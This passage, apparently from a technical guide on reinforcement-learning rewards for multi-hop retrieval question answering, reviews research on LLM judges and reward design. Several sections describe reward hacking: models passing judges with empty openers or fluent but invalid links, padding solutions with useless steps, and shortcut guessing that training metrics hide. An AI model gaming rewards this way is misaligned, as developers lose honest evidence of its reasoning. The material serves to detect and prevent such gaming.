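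Liu and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, half from MuSiQue and a quarter each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Faithful" is the share of responses that the judge rated consistent overall.

| | MuSiQue: correct | Faithful | HotpotQA: correct | Faithful | 2WikiMultihopQA: correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% | 58.5% | 56.5% | 83.3% | 57.9% | 76.9% |
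| Fixed rules only | 51.5% | 82.0% | 62.5% | 94.8% | 76.5% | 94.7% |
| Fixed rules and judge | 53.1% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 96.8% |

Most of the improvement in faithfulness came without the judge reward. Adding it raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points and faithfulness by 1.5 to 2.3 points across these three datasets and four response formats. Those gains are surprisingly uniform for separately trained models, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so a replication would be useful. Running the judge on four extra processors added 22.6% to training time.

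The same model judged responses in training and evaluation, so some of the gain in faithfulness could come from the trained model learning what this judge accepts. That wouldn't explain the gain in accuracy, which was measured by exact match with the answer key.

To check the judge, two annotators applied its four questions to 500 MuSiQue traces from the trained model. They agreed with it 93% of the time on average. But most of the traces were sound, so the judge could reach high agreement while missing many of the bad ones. Of the 80 traces where the annotators found that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning, the judge passed 9, or 11%. Of the 108 where they found that a cited document didn't support a claim, it passed 25, or 23%.

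After training in a format with no plan, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, got 0% of answers exactly right on all three datasets, yet the judge called 84% to 92% of its responses faithful. The model may have learned to copy a sentence from a document and repeat it as the answer. Such a response would be well supported and consistent, and when there is no plan, the judge isn't asked whether the reasoning addresses the user's question.

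Accuracy was also higher than faithfulness on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles that CRAFT hadn't trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 63.5% correctly, but the judge accepted only 48.7% of its responses. At least 14.8% of the responses therefore had the right answer with reasoning that the judge rejected.

### Penalizing unexplained jumps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a flaw in mathematical reasoning similar to the one in response 4. In a Miracle Step, the working breaks down and the correct answer then appears with no derivation. One likely reason is that the model already has access to the answer. When the model had to answer without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems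 with other kinds of flawed reasoning.

To remedy this, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a separate rubric for each problem. A rubric might require a solution to check that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it. A 4-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate Gemini's scores, then marked each solution out of 10. This Rubric Reward Model replaced the answer reward in training another 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems.

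Compared with training on answers alone, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, a drop of 71%. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer working. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Mang and colleagues left solutions to which Gemini had given full marks out of the 71% figure, reasoning that a rubric reward can't address flaws that the rubric misses. This is a significant limitation because it excludes the cases where a model might have learned to fool the scorer. Such cases exist, since 17.6% of the solutions that the Rubric Reward Model scored 10 out of 10 in a separate test were flawed.

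In the evaluation, Gemini also checked the solutions for flaws. The comparison with people's judgments is reassuring, because Gemini passed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, though it rejected 93 of the 555 they considered sound.

The approach should transfer well to multi-hop questions, because datasets such as MuSiQue already contain the intermediate answers. A rubric for the Harrow Bridge question could give credit for identifying Maren from D1 and taking her birthplace from D4, and deduct it for using Aslund's birthplace. It should also accept other valid routes, in case another document names the designer. Rubrics can contain mistakes too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for checking with a model whether each rubric item is correct and relevant to the problem. For retrieval, the developer would need to add the documents to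 that prompt.

### Judges that reward fluent text

A language model used as a judge may respond to the style of an argument as well as its content. Most of the direct evidence on this is from 2025.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped producing solutions and was writing only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted as correct. The judge only had to compare each response with a reference answer, which is easier than checking an inference.

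They then tested ten empty responses on several judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, averaged over the ten.

| Judge | General-knowledge questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 25.6% |

The stronger judges did well on general knowledge, which is closer than math to retrieval question answering, but Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single space as the answer to 57.7% of MATH problems. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Checking a judge only on ordinary responses can therefore miss a weakness that the model will learn to exploit during training.

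Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average acceptance rate for empty responses from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions and added these sentences to the judge's training data as wrong answers. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty responses and still agreed with people about as often as before. A developer could add fluent but invalid links to the training data in the same way.

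Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested small reward models for mathematics by changing their input. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem. The average accuracy of its picks was 66.5% when the input included the problem and 66.1% when it didn't. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check whether a solution is coherent and largely ignore the problem.

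That conclusion seems too strong. Solutions often restate the problem, so a reward model may not need to see it separately. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong problems, the accuracy of one reward model's picks from eight solutions fell from 35.2% to 24.0%, slightly worse than using no reward model. The model was clearly using the problem when it had one. A developer can still use this method to test whether a judge uses the documents, by removing or swapping them.

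In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) examined reward models that score each step. In their example, a step containing the impossible constraint 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 received a score of 0.973. They attribute such errors to features such as step length and common phrases, which may have been more frequent in the steps that annotators rated highly. This example alone can't establish the cause, but they also found internal features of the reward model that were more active on wrong steps with high scores. Correcting for these internal features improved accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while intervening on random features had little effect.

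Newer reward models still have some of these problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong ones in their 2026 conference paper *One Bias After Another* and found biases related to length, overconfidence and the styles of particular models. However, these models predict which response people will prefer, which is a different task from checking an inference. None of these experiments tested a 2026 frontier model on invalid links. Such a model would probably judge the Harrow Bridge responses correctly, but training needs a judgement on every response, so developers have a reason to use a smaller, cheaper model.

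### When judge errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how such errors affect GRPO. The result depends on Youden's index, J, which is the share of valid responses that the judge accepts minus the share of invalid ones that it accepts:

J = P(accept | valid) − P(accept | invalid)

If J is positive, invalid responses become rarer and the errors mostly slow training. If J is zero, training favors neither valid nor invalid responses. If J is negative, invalid responses come to dominate. Rad and colleagues tested this on programming tasks with artificial errors and found the boundary where the theory predicted.

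Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid links and 30% of invalid ones, so J is 0.6. If half the model's links are invalid, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. A valid link then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.49, or +0.61, and an invalid one has −0.61. With a perfect judge, these would be +1 and −1, so the judge's errors weaken the signal by about 40% but don't change its direction.

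The judges described above would easily pass this test. CRAFT's judge has a J of about 0.86 for deciding whether the answer follows from the reasoning, using the annotators' labels. Gemini has a J of about 0.80 for detecting mathematical flaws.

But the formula in *Rate or Fate?* uses a single acceptance rate for all invalid responses, and a judge that favours fluent text doesn't have one. Suppose the judge rejects nearly all clumsy invalid links but accepts nearly all fluent ones:

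| Kind of link | Share at the start | Judge accepts | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 50% | 90% | +0.68 |
| Invalid and clumsy | 40% | 5% | −1.04 |
| Invalid and fluent | 10% | 95% | +0.78 |

At the start, the judge accepts 90% of valid links and 23% of invalid ones, so J is 0.67. Training quickly removes the clumsy links, and the share of valid links rises towards 83%. But the fluent invalid links have a slightly higher advantage than the valid ones throughout. Once the clumsy links are gone, J falls to 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, and the fluent invalid links slowly replace the valid ones.

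A developer who stopped training early would see only the improvement. An answer reward would penalize fluent but invalid links only when they lead to wrong answers. The next section covers how to combine an answer reward with the language model's judgment.

### Validating a judge on matched pairs

An average error rate can hide the judge's sensitivity to style, so the developer needs to measure this separately from its response to the inference. The developer can do so with matched pairs. Some pairs differ only in the connective, and the judge should give both versions the same score. Others differ only in the inference, and the judge should pass only the version whose inference holds.

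Responses 1 and 2 already form a pair that differs only in "Therefore". Responses 2 and 3 are less suitable for testing the inference, because the answer changes too and a judge could tell them apart by recognizing "Tolvik". A better partner for response 2 is:

"According to D2, Per Aslund designed the Harrow Tunnel. According to D4, Ilse Maren was born in Tolvik. Therefore, the designer was born in Tolvik."

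Both premises are true, they come from different documents, and the answer is right. But nothing connects Maren with the bridge. Removing "Therefore" gives a fourth version, so each question provides two valid responses and two invalid ones. With 200 questions, the acceptance rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | No connective | "Therefore" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | 88% | 92% |
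| Invalid inference | 6% | 21% |

Adding "Therefore" raises acceptance by 4 points when the inference is valid and by 15 points when it isn't. The most important comparison is between the valid version that the judge accepts least often and the invalid version it accepts most often. The judge accepts the plain valid link 88% of the time and the fluent invalid one 21% of the time, a margin of 67 points. If this margin were negative, training could replace valid links with invalid ones even if the judge's average accuracy were high.

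Connectives are only one aspect of style, so the developer should make further versions that are longer, more confident or full of citations. A few other tests follow from the experiments above:

- Change the town in D4 but leave the response alone. The judge should now reject the response, because D4 no longer supports the second premise.
- Replace the documents with those from another question. A judge that still accepts the response isn't checking the documents.
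- Submit "Therefore, the answer follows from the documents" with no premises. The judge should give it nothing.

Two people should label the pairs without seeing the judge's scores, since an edit meant to break an inference can leave it valid. If the judge fails, the developer can add some of the pairs to its training data and retest it on pairs built from different questions. The test set should also include traces from the model in training, because that model may produce a style of reasoning that the pairs don't cover.

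## Combining the rewards and watching for gaming during training

A developer may now have several scores for each response: one for the answer, a judge's score for the link, and perhaps a small bonus for connectives. The training program has to combine them, and it can easily give a minor bonus influence far out of proportion to its size.

### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Reward shaping adds terms to the main reward to guide learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when a designer can do this without changing which behaviour is best.

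Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. Each round trip then gains 1 point, so the bicycle scores higher by never arriving. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

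The solution is to give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising that state is, and to pay only for changes in it. Moving from s to s′ earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards worth less. The theorem states that with any such F, every optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the shaped task is also optimal for the original task, and vice versa. The shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. For the bicycle, moving back now loses the 3 points that moving forward gained. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition: without discounting, the extra rewards must add up to zero over any route that returns to its starting point.

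For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole response form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(prompt)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(sₙ)] = Φ(end) − Φ(prompt)

Without discounting, the theorem requires Φ(end) to be zero, so the shaping rewards for a response add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to a question. Suppose the potential in the Harrow Bridge example is 0.5 for each needed fact stated so far. Response 2 earns 0.5 for the fact from D1 and 0.5 for the fact from D4, then loses 1 when it ends. The guess in response 4 earns 0.5 and then loses 0.5, so both responses total zero. Ordinary GRPO uses only the totals, so this shaping has no effect on it.

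Shaping can still affect algorithms that credit individual steps. In Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, a potential based on distance to the goal sped up learning. In the step-by-step version of GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the shaping part of a step's credit before normalization equals the negative of the potential just before the step. That potential doesn't depend on what the model writes next, so on average it can't favour one continuation over another, though it may make the updates more or less noisy.

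By contrast, a connective bonus that the model keeps at the end changes which responses are best. If we ignore GRPO's normalization, a bonus of 0.1 makes writing "therefore" worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by nearly 10 percentage points.

### How a bonus of 0.1 can count as much as a correct answer

Suppose the model writes four wrong answers to a question, and one of them contains a connective that earns 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433. The response with the connective has an advantage of

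(0.1 − 0.025) / 0.0433 = 1.73

If one answer had been correct and worth 1, with no bonuses, its advantage would also have been (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. The program therefore reinforces a wrong answer with a connective as strongly as a lone correct answer. A bonus of 0.001 would have practically the same effect. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, but this shrinks the advantage noticeably only when the bonus is about as small as the constant.

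The bonus works as intended in a group with both correct and incorrect answers. If the rewards are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65, so the connective makes little difference. Problems arise when a group's answers are all incorrect or all correct, which can be common. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight will be all incorrect, and if it does so 95% of the time, the same share will be all correct.

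*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) skips groups with no differences in reward and updates the model only once it has collected enough useful samples. A developer who adds a connective bonus to such a system should choose the groups by their answer rewards alone. Otherwise, differences in the bonus will make a group of entirely wrong answers look useful.

### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

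Gating means paying one reward only when another condition is met. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and b equal to 1 for a response with a connective, both otherwise 0, a gated reward is

reward = c + 0.1 × c × b

If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is zero and the bonus has no effect. If all four answers are right and only one response has a connective, the rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1. The answer reward cancels out, so the bonus alone determines which response training reinforces. The response with the connective gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers, so the gated bonus can gain influence late in training.

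Gating on the answer doesn't stop guessing either. The four Harrow Bridge responses would earn 1, 1.1, 0 and 1.1, with advantages of +0.43, +0.65, −1.73 and +0.65. Response 4, a guess, scores higher than response 1, which makes a valid join without a connective.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for gating from experiments in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over. Gating it on correctness had a much larger effect. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of overlong responses under GRPO rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks and stayed the same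 on the fourth. Connectives are also much easier to produce than correct answers, so giving a low weight to a reward for them may do little to prevent gaming.

### Caps, schedules and normalization

A cap limits how much a response can gain by adding connectives. If four wrong answers have one, two, three and four connectives worth 0.1 each, the one with four gets an advantage of +1.34. With a cap of one connective, all four earn 0.1 and the advantages are zero. But if only one response has any connectives, its advantage is +1.73 with or without the cap.

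A designer could also start with a bonus and gradually reduce it to zero, so that only the answer reward remains. But in standard GRPO, when a group's answers are all wrong or all right, the bonus keeps almost full influence until its weight is practically zero, then suddenly has none. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) instead gradually increases the weight of an auxiliary reward, and applies it after normalization, so the weight does control the size of the effect.

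That method comes from *GDPO*, which normalizes each reward separately, takes their weighted sum, and then normalizes that sum across the whole batch. Another option is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, a step that *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes as optional. The table below shows how these choices affect a bonus with a weight of 0.1. Each column gives the advantage of the one response in four that differs from the others.

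| Method | All wrong, one connective | All right, one connective | One right, no connectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added, standard GRPO | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Bonus gated on a correct answer | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| No division by standard deviation | +0.075 | +0.075 | +0.75 |
| Separate normalization, before the batch step | +0.17 | +0.17 | +1.73 |
| Skip groups whose answers are all right or all wrong | 0 | 0 | +1.73 |

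Leaving out the division keeps the bonus at a tenth of the answer reward, but a reward that small may have no effect. When Liu and colleagues left it out in a tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the required format 0% of the time, compared with 76.3% under standard GRPO. Average accuracy was about the same, at 29.3% and 30.2%. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may be why the model didn't learn the format. This is a serious failure when the format is required, but a developer might not mind if a connective bonus had no effect.

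Separate normalization did better in the same task, with 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalization but drifted down when the program added the rewards before normalizing them. The paper explains that the reward with the larger variance dominates the sum. The batch step still needs watching, because if nearly every group in a batch has only correct answers, the answer reward varies little and this step can scale the connective bonus back up.

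*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues for normalizing each reward separately because an easy format reward saturates early and outweighs the accuracy reward. But a reward that every response earns cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean, so the harm would have to come before saturation or from the few responses that still don't earn it.

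The simplest choice for a connective bonus is to skip groups whose answers all agree. This also discards groups where a judge could have separated valid links from guesses, so a developer who uses a judge should apply this rule only to the connective bonus.

### Combining the answer with the judge

The previous section described a judge that accepts 90% of valid links and 95% of fluent invalid ones, so that training on its verdict alone eventually favours the invalid ones. An answer reward can correct this if invalid links often lead to wrong answers. Suppose valid links lead to the right answer 95% of the time, and the program pays 1 only if the judge accepts the link and the answer is correct. Assuming the judge's mistakes don't depend on whether the answer is right, the average rewards are:

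| | Valid link | Fluent invalid link |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Both required, guesses right 20% of the time | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Both required, guesses right 95% of the time | 0.86 | 0.90 |

When the documents contain five plausible towns, as in the middle row, the combined reward clearly favours the valid link. In the last row, the question has a shortcut, and the combined reward still favours the invalid link. Filtering out such questions helps more here than a slightly better judge would.

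Requiring both also gives no reward to correct, valid responses that the judge wrongly rejects. A softer rule gives a correct answer 1, plus another 0.5 if the judge also accepts the link. With an accurate judge, the Harrow Bridge responses then receive 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 1, and the guess has an advantage of zero, compared with −1.00 if both were required. The softer rule is safer until the judge has passed the matched-pair test, after which the stricter rule is better.

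### Earning reward with needless steps

Adding process rewards to answer rewards can teach a model to pad its solutions, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in an early study, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained small models on mathematics with Proximal Policy Optimization, adding a reward model's score for each step. Because the scores were positive and were summed, a longer solution could receive a higher reward. The model learned to write steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 but did nothing to solve the problem. Some later outputs contained steps that were just one word or an emoji.

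Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

clipped reward = min(score − η, 0)

A good step then gets no reward and a bad one loses points, so padding never raises the total. The second remedy, Delta, gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing. The rewards therefore add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. Unlike the total from potential-based shaping, that total depends on what the model wrote, so it wouldn't fully cancel in GRPO.

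| Reward, Qwen2-1.5B | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Answer only | 30.58% |
| Answer and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| Answer and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer, clipping and Delta | 31.44% |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the answer reward by less than a point. Penalizing length was less reliable. When Gao and colleagues padded a solution, the padded version could still score higher than the original despite a length penalty.

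Rewarding each connective has the same flaw as using the raw step scores, because the model can always raise the total by adding another sentence with "therefore". By analogy with clipping, one could penalize a missing link instead of rewarding each one. After GRPO subtracts the mean, a penalty of 0.1 for having no valid link is identical to a bonus of 0.1 given at most once per response.

### Penalties on good steps in failed answers

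An outcome reward gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it also penalizes useful steps in failed answers, such as finding Ilse Maren in D1 in response 3.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated how often training penalizes correct searches when models search in several turns. They counted a penalized search as probably correct if every document it returned had also appeared in a successful response to the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of Qwen2.5-7B's penalized intermediate steps were probably correct. The measure is imperfect because a successful response may also have retrieved irrelevant documents or guessed the answer.

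Their method, CalibAdv, reduces the penalty in proportion to the share s of a step's documents that successful responses also found:

adjusted advantage = advantage × (1 − s), if the advantage is negative

In a search version of the Harrow Bridge question, suppose the successful responses found D1 and D4, and each search returned one document. In response 3, the step that found D1 would have s = 1 and no penalty, while the step that found D5 would keep its full penalty. CalibAdv doesn't apply this correction to near-duplicate queries, so that the model can't avoid penalties by repeating a good search.

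CalibAdv averaged 56.7 F1 over seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 49.2 for a standard GRPO system whose training collapsed. Another method that avoided collapse scored 54.7, so much of the gain probably comes from stable training. CalibAdv also rebalances the positive and negative advantages of the final answer, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its correction for good steps.

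Partial credit for the answer is a simpler way to give GRPO more to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compares three answer rewards for training Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue. The first rewarded only exact matches, the second used the F1 word overlap as the reward, and the third also gave 0.1 to wrong answers in the right format. After at most 180 steps, average exact-match accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 27.1%, 30.5% and 30.7%. The exact-match reward did worst with all three random seeds, though some runs were still improving when they stopped.

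The gain from partial credit may have little to do with joining facts. On multi-hop questions, models rewarded for exact matches failed to finish 22.8% of their responses, compared with 12.7% for models rewarded for F1 and 5.0% for those rewarded for F1 and format. Among finished responses with two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate. In the failures that Jayadas and colleagues inspected, the most common problem was not identifying the bridge entity, and no version of the reward fixed it. Because F1 measures word overlap, it can even reward a wrong guess of the right type, such as "University of Bergen", which scores 0.67 when the right answer is "University of Oslo".

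Finer credit can also take computing time that would be better spent on more training updates. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scored parts of mathematical solutions by sampling four continuations from each of five points and checking how many reached the right answer. At equal numbers of updates, this method beat the answer-only reward by 1.5 percentage points. But the continuations used 91% of the generated tokens, and at equal training time the method was 7.8 points behind. CalibAdv doesn't need these extra continuations because it uses searches that the model has already made. A developer who trains with a judge should compare the results with those of an answer-only run given the same computing time.

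### What to log during training

The total reward is a poor guide to progress because it can rise while accuracy falls. In one of Jayadas and colleagues' seeds, the version with the format reward reached the highest training reward but the lowest exact-match rate in training. In a single run of a small experiment reported on a forum, rewarding a half-billion-parameter model only for format raised its compliance from 0.438 to 1.000 but cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 0.228 to 0.025.

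The developer should set aside about 500 questions for monitoring, with a separate test set for the final results, and record the following every 50 steps:

- connectives per answer
- accuracy with all the documents
- accuracy with one needed document removed and the distractors left in (the next section explains how to do this properly)
- words per answer
- repetition, as the share of 20-word sequences that have already appeared in the response, counting every repeat

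Entropy and drift from the original model are also worth logging. When Singh and colleagues gave their step reward a high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, but response length stayed within 1% of its value in the low-weight runs. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the drift was about 30 times larger than with a low weight. Wu and colleagues also saw entropy rise before their search models began producing garbled text, then fall as the text became repetitive.

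Here is what gaming might look like on two-hop questions with five plausible answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Connectives per answer | Accuracy | Accuracy, document removed | Words per answer | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 48% | 21% | 45 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 57% | 20% | 49 | 1% |
| 200 | 1.3 | 62% | 22% | 53 | 1% |
| 300 | 2.7 | 63% | 29% | 71 | 3% |
| 400 | 4.8 | 62% | 36% | 108 | 9% |

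Up to step 200, connectives and correct answers both become more common, while accuracy without the document stays close to the 20% expected from guessing. Between steps 200 and 300, accuracy rises by only one point, while accuracy without the document rises by seven. The model is probably learning a shortcut that the extra connectives hide. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the step-300 model, but the step-200 model is better.

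If connectives and length rise while both accuracy figures stay flat, the model is more likely padding its answers. The links may still be sound, so removing the bonus could be enough. If both accuracy figures rise, the model may be guessing better or recalling more from memory, even if the number of connectives stays the same. Flat accuracy without the document doesn't prove that the written link is valid, because the model could use both documents and still explain its answer badly. The developer should therefore read about 50 correct responses at each check, without looking at the judge's scores.

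With 500 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a single small change means little. The following rules are a reasonable starting point, though the thresholds are judgment calls:

1. If connectives rise by half over two checks and accuracy doesn't improve, set the connective bonus to zero and continue.
2. If accuracy without the document is at least 5 points above its starting value at two checks in a row, stop. Return to the last checkpoint before the rise and replace the questions that the model can now answer without the document.
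3. If repetition or length doubles without a gain in accuracy, stop and inspect the responses before changing any weights.
4. If entropy or drift suddenly jumps, pause even if accuracy still looks normal.

Accuracy can fall after a good early result, so it needs checking throughout training. When Gao and colleagues normalized their step scores, accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs, close to the answer-only result, but it fell to 12.36% by the fifth.

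## Testing whether the answer depends on every document

Accuracy with one document missing is a useful warning sign during training, but a finished model needs more tests. Each test below changes one thing about the prompt and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The table shows the expected results on the Harrow Bridge question for a model that combines D1 and D4, one that picks any town it finds, and one that has memorized the answer. The last column assumes the people and places are real.

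| Change | Joins the facts | Picks a town | Remembers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove D1 | Can't tell | Tolvik as often as before | Tolvik |
| Remove D4 | Can't tell | Another town | Tolvik |
| Change "Tolvik" to "Vessan" in D4 | Vessan | Vessan, as often as it chose Tolvik | Tolvik |
| Swap the designers in D1 and D2 | Grenna | Tolvik as often as before | Tolvik |
| Add rival chains | Tolvik | Tolvik less often | Tolvik |
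| Shuffle the documents | Tolvik | Perhaps another town | Tolvik |
| Ask about each step separately | Both right | Possibly wrong | Both right |

The two removals and the designer swap distinguish the first model from the other two. Removing D4 does this only if the model can decline to answer. Otherwise, the first two models would both have to guess another town. Each of the remaining tests rules out a narrower possibility.

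### Removing each needed document

The developer replaces D1 with an irrelevant document and asks the question again, then restores D1 and does the same with D4. Replacing each document rather than just removing it keeps the prompt about the same length and the other documents in their positions. Under Mavi and colleagues' definition of the task, the correct output in both cases is that the documents don't answer the question.

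The two removals test different things. Removing D4 takes the word "Tolvik" out of the prompt, so even a model that picks towns at random from the prompt can no longer give the right answer. Removing D1 leaves the answer in the prompt and takes away only the reason for choosing it.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran removal tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took the questions that a model answered correctly with all its documents, removed the evidence for one step at a time, and recorded how often the answer became wrong. They call the result the Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR:

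BNR = average, over correctly answered questions, of (removals that make the answer wrong / removals tried)

As a control, they removed a similar amount of text that no step needed. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Questions | All documents | Other text removed | Needed evidence removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| HotpotQA with rival chains | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |
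| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |

The control shows that removing text does little harm in itself, but most correct answers also stayed correct when needed evidence was removed. Each HotpotQA question needs two paragraphs, and on average 83.4% of correct answers stayed correct when the evidence from one of them was removed. Even if one removal did no damage, 66.8% must have stayed correct after the other. Memory is the most likely explanation, since the questions are based on Wikipedia. Some comparison questions are also easy to guess, and the rest of an article may repeat a fact after its labelled sentence is removed.

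Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete rival chains, and split some facts into two statements that the reader has to combine. BNR rose to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly. The questions have at most four steps, so a correct answer that survives even one removal loses at least a quarter of its score. At least 77% of the correct answers therefore failed under every removal.

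A smaller experiment with 73 questions added the changes in two steps. BNR averaged 23.3% on the original questions, 57.9% with new names and split facts, and 91.3% after rival chains were also added. Accuracy on the same three versions was 94.9%, 93.0% and 82.8%, so the models could evidently find most answers in the documents when they couldn't recall them. A low BNR on ordinary questions therefore shows that the model didn't need the documents, though it may still be able to combine them.

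BNR can also be high when a model is guessing. A model that guesses at random among five towns each time gets 20% of questions right. It then gets 80% of those wrong without D1 and all of them wrong without D4, so its BNR is 90%. A model that always picks the only town in the prompt has a BNR of 50%, because it fails only without D4. The 48.9% in the table could mean that about half the correct answers depended on both documents, or that nearly all of them depended on only one.

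It is therefore important to look at accuracy alongside BNR and to report each removal separately. On questions that Tao and colleagues built into long documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a BNR of 97.6% but answered only 32.4% correctly, which leaves plenty of room for lucky guesses. They didn't measure BNR for Claude Opus 5, which averaged 82.6% on the same questions.

### The disconnected-reasoning probe

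Trivedi and colleagues developed a more formal version of the removal test in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. It estimates how much of a model's score it could get without ever seeing the needed documents together. For the Harrow Bridge, the steps are:

1. Split the needed documents into two parts, here D1 and D4.
2. Give the model the question and every document except D4. Record its answer and its confidence.
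3. Do the same with every document except D1.
4. Keep the answer with the higher confidence.
5. If that answer is right, and the model was also right with all the documents, count the question as one that disconnected reasoning can answer.

Suppose the model answers "Grenna" with 40% confidence when D4 is missing and "Tolvik" with 55% confidence when D1 is missing. The probe keeps "Tolvik" because it has the higher confidence, and counts the question against the model. If a question needs n documents, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split them into two groups, and success on any one split counts against the model. When answers are scored by F1 instead of as right or wrong, the probe takes the lower of the model's ordinary score and its probe score on each question.

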